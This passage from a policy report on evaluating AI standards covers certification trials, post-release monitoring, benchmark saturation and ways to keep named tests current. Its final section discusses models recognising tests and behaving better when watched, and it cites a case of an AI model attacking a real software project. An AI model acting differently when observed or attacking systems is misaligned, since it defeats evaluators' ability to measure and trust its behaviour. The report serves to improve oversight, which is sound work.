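A government could deal with self-selection by offering to pay for certification and drawing lots among applicants. But the trial would have to be large. If 10% of companies had a serious AI failure each year and certification cut that to 5%, evaluators would need about 435 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, 870, is more than both estimates of the number of certified organisations worldwide. If only half of the winners got certified, each group would need about 2,000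 companies.

A smaller trial could count events more common than serious failures, such as the planted faults that each company's review process catches. That would test whether the standard changes practice, but not whether it reduces harm to people.

Researchers can study the effects of older standards because good records exist. ISO has surveyed certificates for decades, and IAF CertSearch (2025) offers the figures from 1993 to 2024. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary Canadian research using more than 20 years of data on the environmental management standard. A 1% increase in certificates was associated with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP. This does not prove that the standard caused the reduction, since countries with more certificates may also have had stricter environmental laws. Even a correlational study like this is not possible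 for AI, because there is no official count of certificates and no measure of harm as consistent as national emissions figures.

### Monitoring after release

Most data on harm must come from systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 practitioners in spring 2025 for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). They sorted monitoring into six kinds.

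| Kind of monitoring | Question | Problems that practitioners or researchers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Little knowledge of who uses it and how it changes their behaviour |
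| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Models may behave deceptively when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; rules keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; open-weight models are hard to follow after release |

Some problems affect all six kinds of monitoring. Practitioners lacked trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how. Developers often cannot see how customers use their models, and customers know little about how the models work. Companies have few incentives to share information about incidents, and detailed logs can expose users' private information. Monitoring also costs money, especially when people have to review long tasks by AI agents.

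Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. But the comments reflect what participants thought worth mentioning and don't measure how common or serious each problem is. AI 800-4 lists problems without giving a method for monitoring, so a company that wants to monitor a chatbot still has to design its own programme.

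The most important gap in evaluating standards is the lack of performance baselines. A company that starts monitoring only after it adopts a standard has no earlier figures to compare with. A standards organisation could ask a few future adopters to start recording the same kinds of failures while it is still drafting the standard. That would take much less work than reconstructing the data years later.

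### How quickly a named test goes out of date

ISO standards are normally reviewed every five years, so the review of ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is due by the end of 2028. New editions can take longer. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, had no new edition between 2015 and 2026, as ANSI's *Why Is ISO 9001 the Universal Standard?* shows. Such intervals are tolerable for a management standard because responsibilities, records and audits change slowly.

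Tests of frontier AI can go out of date much faster. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models.

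UK AISI's simulated company networks followed a similar course. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. About eight months later, on 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The result may overstate the models' ability somewhat, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

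Suppose a committee had started work in July 2025 on a standard that named FrontierMath's hardest tier. If the committee took the 36 months that ISO now allows before the approval stage, the standard would appear in the second half of 2028, about two years after the test had stopped being useful. The first review would come around 2033. If each replacement test also stayed useful for 14 months, the committee would need about seven tests between starting work and the first review.

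Not every test will age this fast, since AI is progressing unusually quickly in mathematics and hacking. But the concern is widespread, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

How much a test's ageing matters depends on how its score is used. A saturated test can't rank the best models, but it can still trigger safeguards. A rule that any model able to break into a certain network needs strong protection against misuse still makes sense when every frontier model can do it, though the rule can't identify which models need even stronger protection. A cap on scores that no model may exceed works less well, because it would soon block every new frontier model and governments would come under pressure to drop it.

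Tests of safe behaviour become outdated in a different way, because developers can train a model on requests like the known test requests until it passes. The model's score then improves more than its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Ways to keep a standard current

Roberts and Ziosi propose leaving detailed methods to faster bodies. Those methods must still be connected to the standard, and there are three main ways to do that.

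| Remedy | How the test changes | What happens if nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard fixes the process and points to a separate test | The test's owner publishes a new version | The old test stays in force | The owner can change the requirement without a vote |
| Expiry date | The committee renews or replaces the test | The requirement lapses | A gap with no test at all |
| Register of accepted tests | An institute adds, updates and retires entries | Entries go stale, but readers can see their age | Dependence on one institute's money and independence |

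The first option needs few new procedures. A standard can refer to a particular edition of another document or to whatever edition is latest. Referring to the latest edition keeps the test current, but it also lets the test's owner make the standard stricter or weaker, which is one more reason for the owner to be independent of the developers being tested.

An expiry date forces someone to review the test. A fixed period, such as 12 months, is easy for companies to plan around. Expiry could also depend on an event, such as a model scoring above 90%, which reflects how outdated the test is more closely than a fixed period does. But if a requirement lapses on expiry, developers who dislike it have a reason to delay its replacement. The old test should therefore remain as a minimum until a new one is ready.

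A register would give the most information. For each test, it could list the current version, the date of the last check, the best known score and any known faults. It could also show whether the test can still be used to compare models or only as a trigger. An institute could update an entry within days. Companies would need protection from sudden changes, such as a rule that results from the previous version remain valid for six months.

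The register's reliability would depend on the institute that kept it. The US centre would be a risky choice because it has a small budget and reportedly faces limits on what it may publish. A register kept jointly by several members of the international network would be harder for one government to shut down, but the members would have to agree on each entry.

A new test needs a new threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that solves half of the tasks in an old test. If the institute switched to a harder test and kept the limit at half, the rule would no longer cover some models that used to need safeguards. Before switching, the institute should run the same models on both tests. If models that solve half of the old tasks typically solve about 20% of the new ones, the equivalent limit is about 20%.

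The best arrangement would combine all three remedies. The standard would set the process and the conditions an acceptable test must meet, the register would list the tests, and every entry would need regular renewal. This would cost more than naming one benchmark, because someone has to keep building new tests.

### When models recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem that replacing old tests does not solve. Rao and colleagues note the suspicion that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When UK AISI replayed a scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The lower attack rate may reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

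A falling violation rate can be misleading if newer models recognise more of the tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of runs when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, evaluators will see violations in 3% of runs. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises three-quarters of the tests, they will see violations in 1%. The measured rate has fallen by two-thirds, although the new model is just as likely to break the rule in ordinary use.

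A test named in a standard is especially easy for models to recognise because descriptions of it will probably end up in training data. Hiding tasks, changing them often and making them closely resemble real work can make recognition harder. A standard could also require evaluators to report how often a model mentioned being tested and to give the results of those runs separately. This can reveal a problem, though it can't rule one out because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

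Monitoring provides an independent check on the test. If violations are much more common in a sample of real use than in the test, the test is missing something and the institute should replace it, even if it has not expired. This comparison requires developers to record violations the same way before and after release, and AI 800-4 shows that most are far from able to do this.
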